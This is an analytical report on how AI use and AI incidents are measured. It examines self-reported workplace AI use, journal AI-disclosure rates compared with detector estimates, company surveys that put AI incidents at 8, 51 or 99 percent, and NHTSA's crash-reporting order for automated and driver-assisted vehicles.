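Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft, 731 of whom also agreed to share software records of their AI use. Among those who did not manage other people, 62 percent said they used generative AI daily or almost daily. Microsoft sells such tools and encourages its staff to use them, so employees have little reason to hide their use and some reason to exaggerate it. Only 17 percent of those invited took the survey, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

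Logs from other companies show much lower figures. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports an experiment at very large firms in which 38 percent of workers randomly assigned a Copilot license used it in an average week. Rates at individual firms ranged from 9 to 75 percent. The logs cover only Copilot, so the difference from the Microsoft survey does not measure exaggeration. But counting everyone with a license as a user would greatly overstate weekly use of Copilot.

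### Where employers reward AI use

The pressure that Allen thinks may lead executives to overstate AI use could also affect their employees. On the podcast, Imas argued that employees would then report more AI use for themselves than for their colleagues. He had no data on this, and the best evidence comes from other behaviours that people approve of. In the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues reviewed, people were more likely to falsely claim that they had voted or been vaccinated against Covid than to falsely deny it.

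Talking to an interviewer can increase overstatement. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 4.2 percent of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted in the 2019 local elections, compared with 2.8 percent of those who answered online. The rate of false denials was 0.3 percent in both groups.

Employers often ask about AI use less privately than that. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, the software company commissioned the study, and an employee interviewed colleagues on live video calls, which could encourage people to exaggerate. But of the 65 employees who answered a question about AI policy, 59 either knew of no policy or were unclear about its details. Some of them may have understated their use in case it broke a rule, as might students, or authors who have to tell a journal that AI helped write their paper. Without logs, it is unclear whether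 the employees' answers overstate or understate their actual use.

If the bias does run in opposite directions, surveys can show differences between organizations that do not exist. Suppose that 70 percent of people use AI both at a university that discourages it and at a company that rewards it. The university's survey will show 56 percent if a fifth of its users deny using AI, and the company's will show 76 percent if a fifth of its non-users claim to use it. A company that moves from banning chatbots to promoting them could also record a large rise in adoption even if nobody changes how they work.

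## Scientific journals: compulsory disclosure of AI writing

Authors who submit a paper to a scientific journal often have to disclose AI writing, whereas employees can usually skip a question about their AI use. He and Bu (2025) found in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* that about 70 percent of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI writing in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. Researchers can also check the text with a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote or rewrote a passage. Detectors make mistakes, but their results don't depend on what authors choose to admit. Comparing disclosures with detector results therefore gives a rough capture rate for compulsory reporting.

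### What authors declare

The JAMA Network medical journals ask authors whether AI helped create or edit their manuscript. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, counted the answers at 13 of these journals. The share declaring AI use rose from 1.6 percent in September 2023 to 4.2 percent in May 2025. The BMJ Group's biomedical journals also required an answer, and *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions* found that authors declared AI use in 5.7 percent of submissions in 2024.

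Few published papers declare AI use. He and Bu searched 75,172 full texts published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, found such disclosures in 15 of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* (0.2 percent), although 4.1 percent of manuscripts submitted to that journal declared AI use.

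Some of that twentyfold difference comes from how the disclosures were counted. Wolfrath and colleagues included articles from before the journal asked the question, searched only for named language models, and left out uses other than writing. But about half of the declarations at the 13 journals concerned language and editing. If the same share applied at *JAMA Network Open*, those declarations would still accompany 2 percent of submissions. Many declarations therefore seem to go unpublished, either because the journal rejects the manuscript or because the statement is left out of the printed acknowledgments.

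Computer science conferences get much higher disclosure rates. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined the language processing conference EMNLP and the machine learning conference ICLR. ICLR made a section on AI use mandatory for its 2027 conference. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read a random sample of 160 submissions and found none stating that the authors had used no AI.

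| Papers | Number | Declared AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, published 2023–25 | 75,172 | 0.1% |
| *JAMA Network Open*, published 2022–25 | 7,251 | 0.2% |
| 13 JAMA Network journals, submitted 2023–25 | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| 49 BMJ Group journals, submitted 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted | 3,216 | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submitted | 19,525 | 64% |
| ICLR 2027, sample of submissions | 160 | 100% |

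One of the 160 reported AI only as part of its research method.

### What detectors find

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes ten journals, could run a detector on both rejected and accepted manuscripts. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale analyzed 46,500 abstracts submitted from 2021 through 2024. To measure false alarms, they ran the detector on 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it flagged 40, or 0.22 percent. It flagged 2,749 of the 11,959 abstracts submitted in 2024, or 23 percent, but only 10 percent of that year's methods sections. It could not distinguish AI-drafted text from text that AI had translated or edited.

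Wolfrath and colleagues used a commercial detector, Originality.AI, to identify articles that were probably more than 10 percent AI-generated. It flagged 195 of the 7,251 articles, and the share flagged rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3 percent in March 2025. Only six of the 195 disclosed AI use. The detector missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed it.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

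For a text detector, sensitivity is the share of AI-assisted texts it flags, and specificity the share of human texts it does not. The flagged texts include correct detections and false alarms:

**flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)**

Solving for the true share gives

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

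The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if nobody used AI. The denominator is the difference between the detector's flag rates for AI-assisted and human texts. If that difference is small, the formula greatly magnifies any error in the numerator.

Specificity was 99.8 percent on the AACR's old manuscripts. For sensitivity, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model rewrite 642 published abstracts and tested two commercial detectors. Among the 2023–25 abstracts, Pangram flagged 97.3 percent of those the model had written from scratch based on the article and 80.1 percent of those it had only refined. GPTZero flagged 48.5 percent of the refined ones.

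If the AACR's detector performed like Pangram and authors used AI only to refine their abstracts, the estimate for 2024 would be (0.230 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.801 + 0.998 − 1), or 28.5 percent. The table gives estimates for other sensitivities and for a specificity one percentage point lower. For *JAMA Network Open*, it uses a sensitivity of 40 percent because the detector flagged six of the 15 articles that disclosed AI use.

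| Texts | Flagged | Sensitivity | True share at 99.8% specificity | True share at 98.8% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACR abstracts, if AI wrote them afresh | 23.0% | 97.3% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| AACR abstracts, if AI refined them (Pangram) | 23.0% | 80.1% | 28.5% | 27.6% |
| AACR abstracts, if AI refined them (GPTZero) | 23.0% | 48.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| *JAMA Network Open*, whole period | 2.7% | 40% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
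| *JAMA Network Open*, March 2025 | 11.3% | 40% | 27.9% | 26.0% |

Lowering specificity by one percentage point hardly changes the AACR estimates, but it cuts the estimate for *JAMA Network Open* over the whole period by about 40 percent. The 15 disclosing articles would then be 5.4 percent of the AI-assisted ones instead of 3.3 percent. At a specificity of 97 percent, the formula gives a negative share of AI-assisted articles, because the expected false positives outnumber the flagged articles.

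An error of one percentage point is quite possible. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent of articles in the months before generative AI became popular. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positives increased tenfold when the researchers accepted lower confidence and counted texts labelled "mixed".

Specificity may also have changed since ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged none of Karr and colleagues' original abstracts from 2013–15, but it flagged 14.9 percent of those from 2023–25, with rates ranging from 2.1 percent in chemistry to 26.6 percent in theology. Some of the flagged abstracts were probably written with AI, but others may be in a style that the detector mistakes for AI, and nobody has a record of which are which.

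For most of these estimates, however, sensitivity matters more. The AACR figure doubles from 23.5 percent at the highest sensitivity in the table to 47.2 percent at the lowest. The *JAMA Network Open* sensitivity was estimated from only 15 articles, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 68 percent.

### Estimates of the capture rate

He and Bu modelled the frequencies of adjectives in a large group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing and estimated the share of each. In early 2025, the estimated AI share was roughly 17 percent, about 40 times the disclosure rate of 0.43 percent. They describe this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use, which is a loose reading because the method estimates a share of pooled text, not a share of papers. The disclosure rate is also uncertain. Their sample contained 4,513 full texts from 2025, so at most 19 papers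 disclosed AI use, and chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 25 to 65.

He and Bu's search may also have missed declarations. They counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, and two thirds of their full texts came from journals that publish almost entirely open access. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1 percent of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7 percent in 2025, most of them in articles from Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration.

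Other estimates of AI use are much higher. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) describes work by Holzwarth and colleagues, who estimated from word frequencies that 52 percent of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI writing or editing in 2024, and 89 percent in December 2025. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) cites a study by Sweeney and colleagues in which a detector flagged 89.8 percent of 196 orthopaedic articles. Only 1 percent disclosed AI use, though all ten journals required disclosure.

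| Papers | Declared | Estimated use | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic journals, published | 1.0% | 89.8% | 1% |
| Leading journals, early 2025 | 0.43% | 17% | 2–3% |
| *JAMA Network Open*, published 2022–25 | 0.2% | 4–6% | 3–5% |
| BMJ Group journals, submitted 2024 | 5.7% | 23–52% | 11–25% |

The estimate of AI use in the BMJ row comes from the cancer journals and from Holzwarth and colleagues, so the row is only a rough indication. It is still the closest row to what a regulator would receive, because it counts answers to a compulsory question rather than statements that remained in the published papers.

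### Are authors hiding it?

Some authors knowingly leave out their AI use. In a survey by Oxford University Press, nearly half of journal authors failed to acknowledge the extent of their use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) describes what looks like disguise. After several studies publicized words that chatbots overuse in spring 2024, authors suddenly stopped using some of them, while less publicized ones continued to spread. Authors may have wanted to hide the chatbot's help, or they may just have disliked the style once they noticed it.

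Flagged papers without a declaration are weak evidence of concealment, because an author who wants to hide AI use can also get past the detector. Karr and colleagues ran their AI rewrites through a "humanizer", software designed to evade detection, and the two commercial detectors then flagged fewer than 4 percent of them. The papers that detectors flag probably come mostly from authors who didn't try to avoid detection.

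Authors also risk less by declaring light AI use than many assume. Leysen and colleagues gave six AI reviewers 150 real ICLR submissions and changed only the statement about AI use. None of the reviewers gave significantly different ratings when told that AI had helped with writing, code or research than when told that no AI was used. Three gave significantly lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything. Human reviewers may react differently, but these results suggest that authors have a stronger motive to understate a large role for AI than to deny a small one.

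Unclear rules explain much of the lack of AI disclosure in published papers. Among the 29 orthopaedic and biomedical journals with AI policies that Kelly and colleagues examined, 11 asked for the disclosure in the methods section and four in a separate section, while others asked for it in the cover letter, in several places or without specifying a place. One journal still displayed its former publisher's policy. But confusion about where to disclose cannot explain why few authors said yes when the JAMA Network and the BMJ Group required them to answer a direct question about AI use.

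Researchers who don't disclose AI use may not think their use counts. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, cited by *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), more than 90 percent considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions. Gray reports that the most widely accepted position is that copyediting needs no disclosure, and the 109 computer scientists surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi likewise thought editing rarely needed to be disclosed. According to Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, many journals require disclosure when AI is used to "revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar, though a chatbot asked to fix the grammar often revises the text as well. One reader who commented on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) had used voice recognition software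 for years to dictate text because of a disability. The reader considered the software a form of AI but would resent having it classed with ChatGPT.

The evidence on co-authors is thinner. The person who submits a paper is a proxy respondent for its other authors. In the BMJ data, the odds of a declaration fell by 1 percent with each additional author, even though a larger team has more people who might have used AI. If each author independently has a 20 percent chance of using AI and the submitting author knows only about their own use, the declared share stays at 20 percent for any team size, while true use rises from 49 percent of papers with three authors to 95 percent of papers with thirteen. The share of AI-using papers that declare it then falls from 41 to 21 percent. The BMJ pattern fits this account, but it also fits teams in which one person does all the writing. Running a detector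 on papers from small and large teams would help to distinguish these explanations.

The ICLR figures are the best evidence against concealment as the main cause. In 2026, over a third of submissions had no statement. Authors who wanted to hide their AI use could have written in the mandatory 2027 section that they had used none, but nobody in the sample did. The new section also listed tasks such as implementing methods and interpreting results. Of the 160 papers, 61 reported only help with writing and similar tasks, while 98 reported AI work on code or the research itself. A year earlier, 96.5 percent of statements had mentioned editing and only 16.1 percent had mentioned code. Machine learning researchers are probably less embarrassed about using AI than surgeons are, and AI agents spread during that year, so the new wording does not explain the whole change.

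A statement can also satisfy the rule without describing what happened. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph declaration in 95 ICLR submissions. It stated that the model had only polished the language.

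## Company surveys of AI incidents: 8, 51 and 99 percent

A journal can run a detector on a manuscript, but nobody has a similar tool for finding AI incidents inside companies, so most estimates come from asking managers. Three such surveys between June 2025 and January 2026 found that AI had caused harm, trouble or losses at 8, 51 and 99 percent of organizations.

### What each survey measured

The 8 percent figure appears in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford HAI, which ran the survey with the consulting firm McKinsey. A footnote gives the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The chapter doesn't give the exact question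 or the period it covered, and it is unclear whether respondents saw the definition. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the respondents as people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment.

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger McKinsey survey of people at all levels of their organizations. McKinsey gave respondents whose organizations regularly use AI a list of 14 risks and asked which had led to negative consequences at least once in the past year. Of these respondents, 51 percent reported at least one.

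The highest figure comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025), which surveyed senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these executives, 99 percent reported financial losses from "AI-related risks". EY's press release doesn't give the question's wording or a reference period, though Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* describes the British losses as occurring in the past year.

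| | 8 percent | 51 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conducted by | Stanford HAI and McKinsey | McKinsey | EY |
| What counted | An AI incident, as the OECD defines it | Any of 14 listed consequences | A financial loss from AI-related risks |
| Period | Not stated | Past year | Not stated by EY |
| Survey dates | December 2025–January 2026 | June–July 2025 | July–August 2025 |
| Who answered | Specialists in AI governance, risk or investment | People at all levels | Senior executives with some responsibility for AI |
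| Sample | About 500 organizations | 1,753 people at organizations using AI | 975 executives at large companies |
| "Don't know" | 5% | About 20%, including "not applicable" | Not stated |

### From 8 to 51 percent

McKinsey was involved in both the 8 and 51 percent figures, and it collected them half a year apart. Its commercial interest and the spread of AI in the meantime therefore probably explain little of the difference.

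The definitions differ far more. The OECD's definition, much of which is in legal terms, requires harm. The two most common items on McKinsey's list, inaccuracy (30 percent) and explainability (14 percent), need not involve harm in that sense. A wrong sales figure that a colleague corrects before the report goes out is a negative consequence of inaccuracy, but it would hardly meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

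Those two items account for at most 44 of the 51 points, so at least 7 percent of respondents must have reported some other consequence. The true share is probably much higher, since an organization that had trouble with inaccuracy could easily have had other trouble too. The published results don't show this overlap, so the narrower definition could explain nearly all of the gap or only part of it.

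A longer list also raises the share of respondents who report at least one incident. If each of 14 items had a 5 percent chance of a "yes", independently of the others, that share would be 51 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real "yes" answers cluster in the same organizations, which makes the share smaller, but adding an item still cannot lower it. Specific items also prompt people's memories, as they did in the crime survey.

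The legal wording, if respondents in the smaller survey saw it, may have discouraged some of them from reporting incidents, because reporting an incident under the OECD's definition can mean admitting that the company broke the law. A respondent who ticks "inaccuracy" admits only that a tool made mistakes.

Governance specialists ought to hear of more incidents than the average employee, which should have raised their survey's figure. The narrower definition and the lack of a list probably lowered it by more. The denominator matters less. If the larger survey had included organizations that don't use AI as "no" answers, its figure would have been about 45 percent.

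Surveys that use the word "incident" can also produce high figures. Infosys, which sells technology services, reports in *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* that 95 percent of companies had AI-related incidents in the past two years. The incidents range from regulatory noncompliance to privacy violations and security breaches. The longer period explains little of the difference from the 8 percent figure, because a yearly chance of 8 percent would grow to only about 15 percent over two years if the years were independent.

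Respondents to the Stanford HAI survey may not have used "incident" in the same sense throughout the questionnaire. Asked about the effects of their responsible AI policies, 25 percent of those who chose at least one answer selected a decrease in the number of incidents. Yet only 8 percent of organizations reported any incident in either wave of the survey, and an organization can have fewer incidents only if it had some before. Some respondents may have been thinking of earlier years or of incidents they believed they had avoided. Others probably had in mind smaller events that they had not counted when asked whether they had experienced an AI incident.

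### From 51 to 99 percent

Financial losses from AI are one kind of negative consequence, so they should be less common than negative consequences in general. But EY found them at almost twice as many organizations.

Company size is one possible reason. All of EY's respondents worked for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, compared with 38 percent of participants in McKinsey's larger survey. A company with more AI systems has more chances for something to go wrong. But for size alone to explain the gap, 99 percent of the large organizations in McKinsey's survey would have had to report a consequence, and only about 22 percent of the smaller ones. A difference that wide is possible, but McKinsey's other results differ much less by size. For example, nearly half of respondents from companies with over $5 billion in revenue said they were expanding AI across the organization, compared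 with 29 percent from companies with under $100 million.

EY's idea of a risk is also unusually broad. The most common risks were noncompliance with AI regulations (57 percent), negative effects on sustainability goals (55 percent) and biased outputs (53 percent). In its release on the 100 British respondents, EY (2025) describes the sustainability item as high energy usage. A company could therefore report this risk even if its AI worked perfectly and nobody misused it, because the AI used enough electricity to put a climate target out of reach or simply made the electricity bill larger than planned.

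The size of the losses suggests that many were minor for the companies. About 35 percent of respondents reported a loss of no more than $1 million. The average loss of $4.4 million is less than half a percent of annual revenue for any company in the sample. EY does not publish the answer options, so it is unclear how small a loss respondents could report. Few companies keep an account for "losses from AI-related risks", so an executive would usually have to estimate the amount.

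EY had a commercial reason to prefer a broad question about losses and an alarming headline. It sells advice on AI governance, and in June 2025, four months before it published the results, it launched a set of AI products for risk management. In its press release, EY attributes the losses to "unmanaged AI", although the average respondent's company had already implemented seven of the ten governance measures on EY's list. None of this proves that respondents exaggerated.

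News coverage then dropped some of the qualifications. *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (Sterling, 2025) applied the result to nearly every large company that has introduced AI. The survey covers only executives who had some responsibility for AI and agreed to answer, and EY gives no response rate.

The 99 percent figure mainly shows that executives at large companies can nearly always think of some loss connected with AI when a consultant asks about a wide range of risks, so it should not be read as the share of companies harmed by AI. It is also of little use for research, because only about ten respondents reported no loss, too few to compare with the rest.

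### Nineteen organizations in each wave

Stanford HAI reports that, among organizations with any incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. The chapter concludes that surveyed organizations reported an increase in the number of incidents, but McKinsey's own article on the same survey says that incident frequency "remains stable".

The percentages represent very few organizations. The later wave covered about 500 organizations, and 8 percent of those is about 40. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports more than 750 respondents for the earlier wave, and 8 percent of those is about 60.

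If the published percentages are unweighted, 38 and 64 are the only group sizes near 40 and 60 that reproduce every rounded figure for both the number of incidents and the quality of the response. The next table converts the percentages into numbers of organizations.

| Number of incidents | 2024 wave | 2025 wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27 (42%) | 11 (29%) |
| 3–5 | 19 (30%) | 19 (50%) |
| 6–9 | 8 (13%) | 5 (13%) |
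| 10 or more | 7 (11%) | 3 (8%) |
| Unknown | 3 (5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 64 | 38 |

Nineteen organizations reported three to five incidents in each wave. The percentage rose because fewer organizations reported other numbers, in a smaller sample.

If both samples were random, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 20 to 42 percent for 2024, 35 to 65 percent for 2025, and about 1 to 40 percentage points for the 20-point increase. A standard significance test of the increase gives a p-value of 0.04, or 0.07 with the usual correction for small samples. But this test covers only the category that changed most. A test of all five categories together gives a p-value of about 0.2, which means chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five.

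Among organizations that gave a number, the average barely changed, from 4.3 incidents in the first wave to 4.4 in the second. These averages count "1–2" as 1.5, "3–5" as 4, "6–9" as 7.5 and "10 or more" as 12. A drop in the share with ten or more incidents offset the drop in the share with one or two. McKinsey's description is therefore the better one.

The evidence is weak even for calling the share of organizations with incidents "stable", because sampling error alone means it could have risen or fallen by about 3 points, more than a third of the 8 percent. There is better evidence that confidence declined. Among organizations with incidents, 67 percent rated their response as good or excellent in 2024, compared with 42 percent in 2025, a fall of 25 points with an interval of about 6 to 45. However, neither sample was random, and a different mix of countries or industries could have contributed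 to any of these changes.

### One person's knowledge of a year

Each survey counts what one person knows and is willing to say about an entire organization. Suppose that a respondent hears about each incident with probability k, independently of the others. An organization that had n incidents will then answer "yes" with probability

**1 − (1 − k)ⁿ**

| Share of incidents the respondent hears about | 1 incident | 3 incidents | 10 incidents |
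|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | Over 99% |

A survey of this kind identifies most organizations with many incidents but misses most of those with only one, unless respondents are very well informed. If respondents heard about a quarter of incidents and every affected organization had three, a reported 8 percent would mean a true share of about 14 percent. If each had only one, the true share would be 32 percent. These figures are illustrative and leave out forgetting and concealment, which would raise the estimates further.

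Knowing how many incidents occurred is harder than knowing whether any did. A respondent who hears of only a quarter of them would report three when there were twelve. EY's dollar figures have the same problem, because the executive has to know about the incidents and what each one cost.

Nobody has measured k for AI incidents, but surveys suggest that executives see only part of what happens. In EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, only half of the companies that let employees build their own AI agents have a high level of visibility into what those employees do. Among companies that prohibit the practice, 12 percent admit that they can't see whether it happens anyway. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of organizations unable to determine whether employees use unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3 to 17.6 percent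 within a year. AvePoint, which sells software for controlling such use, commissioned that survey, but executives had to admit ignorance to produce this result, which was not the case for EY's loss figure.

Given this, the 5 percent of organizations that answered "unknown" in the Stanford HAI survey seems surprisingly low. If all of them had experienced an incident, the share of organizations with incidents would be 13 percent instead of 8. The increase in "unknown" answers from 3 to 5 percent between the waves is small enough to be due to chance.

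The 87 percent who answered "no" are a larger source of uncertainty. In the US Census survey, 10 to 14 percent of respondents couldn't say whether their business had used AI at all in the previous two weeks. Governance specialists are unlikely to have been so much more certain about rare events throughout an organization. They know more about AI than the average Census respondent, but some probably answered "no" because no one had told them of an incident. Answering "unknown" may also have felt like admitting they weren't doing their job.

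McKinsey's larger survey, with respondents at all levels, shows more uncertainty. In it, 51 percent reported a consequence, 29 percent chose "none of the above", and the remaining 20 percent or so answered "don't know" or "not applicable". Excluding this last group would raise the share reporting a consequence to about 64 percent.

### When better monitoring raises the count

Singla and colleagues classify roughly 6 percent of respondents as "AI high performers", meaning that they attribute at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. These respondents were more likely than others to report negative consequences, especially intellectual property infringement and problems with regulatory compliance. Sukharevsky, a co-author, suggests that such companies use AI for critical tasks that require sensitive monitoring.

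There could be two reasons for this. High performers said they had deployed twice as many AI applications as others, which creates more opportunities for harm (N in the reporting chain). Monitoring also increases the share of that harm they detect (d). The survey can't separate the two effects. If high performers reported twice as many incidents, their rate per application would be the same as everyone else's, but McKinsey asked whether each consequence had occurred at least once, not how often.

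Monitoring can raise the number of incidents a company reports even while it makes the company safer. Suppose a company has ten incidents a year and detects two. A new monitoring system then prevents four of the ten and detects 80 percent of the rest. The company now reports about five incidents a year, more than twice as many as before, although the true number has fallen by 40 percent.

In general, if monitoring raises the detection rate from d₀ to d₁, the reported number falls only when monitoring prevents more than this share of incidents:

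**1 − d₀/d₁**

In the example, monitoring would have to prevent more than three quarters of all incidents before the company's reported total fell. A regulator or investor who judged companies by reported incidents would rate this one worse than a competitor that had ten incidents and noticed two.

EY reports the opposite pattern. Companies with defined principles for responsible AI experienced 30 percent fewer risks than those without, and EY credits oversight committees and real-time monitoring with similar benefits. Good governance may well prevent harm. But the same executive described both the company's governance and its problems, and someone who wants the company to look well run has a reason to overstate the governance and understate the problems. Companies can also adopt written principles without finding more incidents, because principles alone don't detect them.

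EY says executives in Singapore reported more biased outputs, misinformation and legal liability than the global average. It attributes this partly to faster adoption and regulation that makes companies "especially vigilant in identifying and reporting" problems. If vigilance can raise Singapore's figures, it can also raise those of a well-monitored company elsewhere, so a low figure could mean either good governance or little monitoring.

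A survey that asks each company once also can't show whether monitoring or incidents came first. Singla and colleagues found that organizations were more likely to be working to reduce a risk if they had already experienced its consequences. A harmful incident can lead a company to introduce monitoring, which would make monitored companies look more accident-prone even if monitoring didn't improve detection.

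*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 552 people answered McKinsey's survey in both 2025 and 2026. Asking them again about negative consequences would have shown whether companies that added controls later reported more or fewer, and their 2025 answers could have helped to exclude old events from the 2026 results. The article says which risks organizations are working to reduce but not what share had negative consequences, so there is no published 2026 figure to compare with the 51 percent. Meanwhile, the share of large organizations that had moved AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27 to 40 percent, so large organizations had more systems that could cause incidents and more activity to monitor.

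## Automated vehicles: crash reports backed by sensor data

A company that runs driverless taxis can use recordings from cameras and other sensors to find out what its AI did last year, rather than relying on a manager's memory. These record each trip, so they capture a collision even if nobody complains. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required operators of such vehicles to report their crashes. It also requires reports from the makers of driver-assistance systems for private cars, but these cars often send much less data back to the makers.

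### The Standing General Order

NHTSA requires crash reports through an order that it serves on individual companies. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It names 106 manufacturers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Car owners, dealers and companies that the order doesn't name have no duty to report.

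The order covers automated driving systems (ADS), which do all of the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time but require the driver to stay attentive throughout. A crash is reportable only if the system was on, or someone tried to turn it on, at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

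| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
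| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, meaning information from any source, including vehicle data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company has to report an alleged crash even if it hasn't verified that it happened. It also has to report some crashes in which its car touched nothing, if someone alleges that the car's braking or steering contributed. Companies therefore have less room than hospitals did to decide that an event doesn't have to be reported.

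The maximum civil penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report filed 90 days late could cost about $2.5 million.

### What changed in 2025

NHTSA relaxed the order, although some observers had expected the new administration to repeal it, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Earlier versions required ADS companies to report every crash with any property damage. The new threshold mainly excludes minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car. NHTSA considers reports of minor damage less useful for its investigations.

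The threshold can greatly change the statistics without any change on the road. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year with damage below $1,000, and another vehicle hits the fleet's car in 60 of them. The company used to report all 100 and now reports only the other 40. Its sensors still record every crash, but the public count of minor crashes falls by 60 percent, and the share in which the driverless car hit something rises from 40 to 100 percent.

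Waymo (2025), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped comparing its rate of all reported crashes with a human benchmark because no human crash data have the same lopsided threshold. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, uses driverless crashes only from 2021 to 2024, before the threshold applied. Its method needs no mileage figures and covers every company that filed reports, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people do.

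The amendment also ended monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report. Under the old rule, a company without crashes had to say so, which made a missing form a warning sign.

Another change reduces duplicate reports. When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, such as its manufacturer and software developer, only one now has to report a crash unless another has different information. This makes the total more accurate, but it removes a useful check, since comparing independent reports from two companies would reveal crashes that one of them had left out.

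Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized the new version of the order for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that underreport. In May 2026, after considering fourteen public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It declined to require companies to report near misses or fleet mileage, or to require independent verification of crash reports. It argued that verification would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

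### Private cars with driver assistance

A driverless taxi company owns or operates its cars and can usually retrieve their data soon after a crash, but the maker of a privately owned car may not be able to. NHTSA warns on its crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that manufacturers may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. If the car didn't record it either, the manufacturer can't tell that the crash was reportable.

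In the reporting chain, the manufacturer has to detect the crash (d) and then recognize that its system was involved (r). A driverless taxi's sensors and data link help with both steps. In a private car, both may depend on the driver's account, and a driver who was not watching the road has a reason to say little or to blame the system.

Differences in data access make comparisons between manufacturers unreliable. A manufacturer that receives crash data automatically can look more dangerous than one that relies on customer reports. Similarly, a company that monitors its AI closely can report more incidents than one that doesn't. NHTSA gives the same warning about comparing manufacturers and also cautions against assuming that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

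The order can reward manufacturers for collecting less data, because they have to report a crash only once they have notice of it. After filing, a manufacturer has to pass on new information it receives but doesn't have to look for more. The broad definition of notice limits the problem for conspicuous crashes, since a news story counts as notice. It helps much less with a collision that sends one person to hospital and never makes the news. A law on general AI systems would create a similar incentive if its reporting deadline ran from the developer's discovery of an incident.

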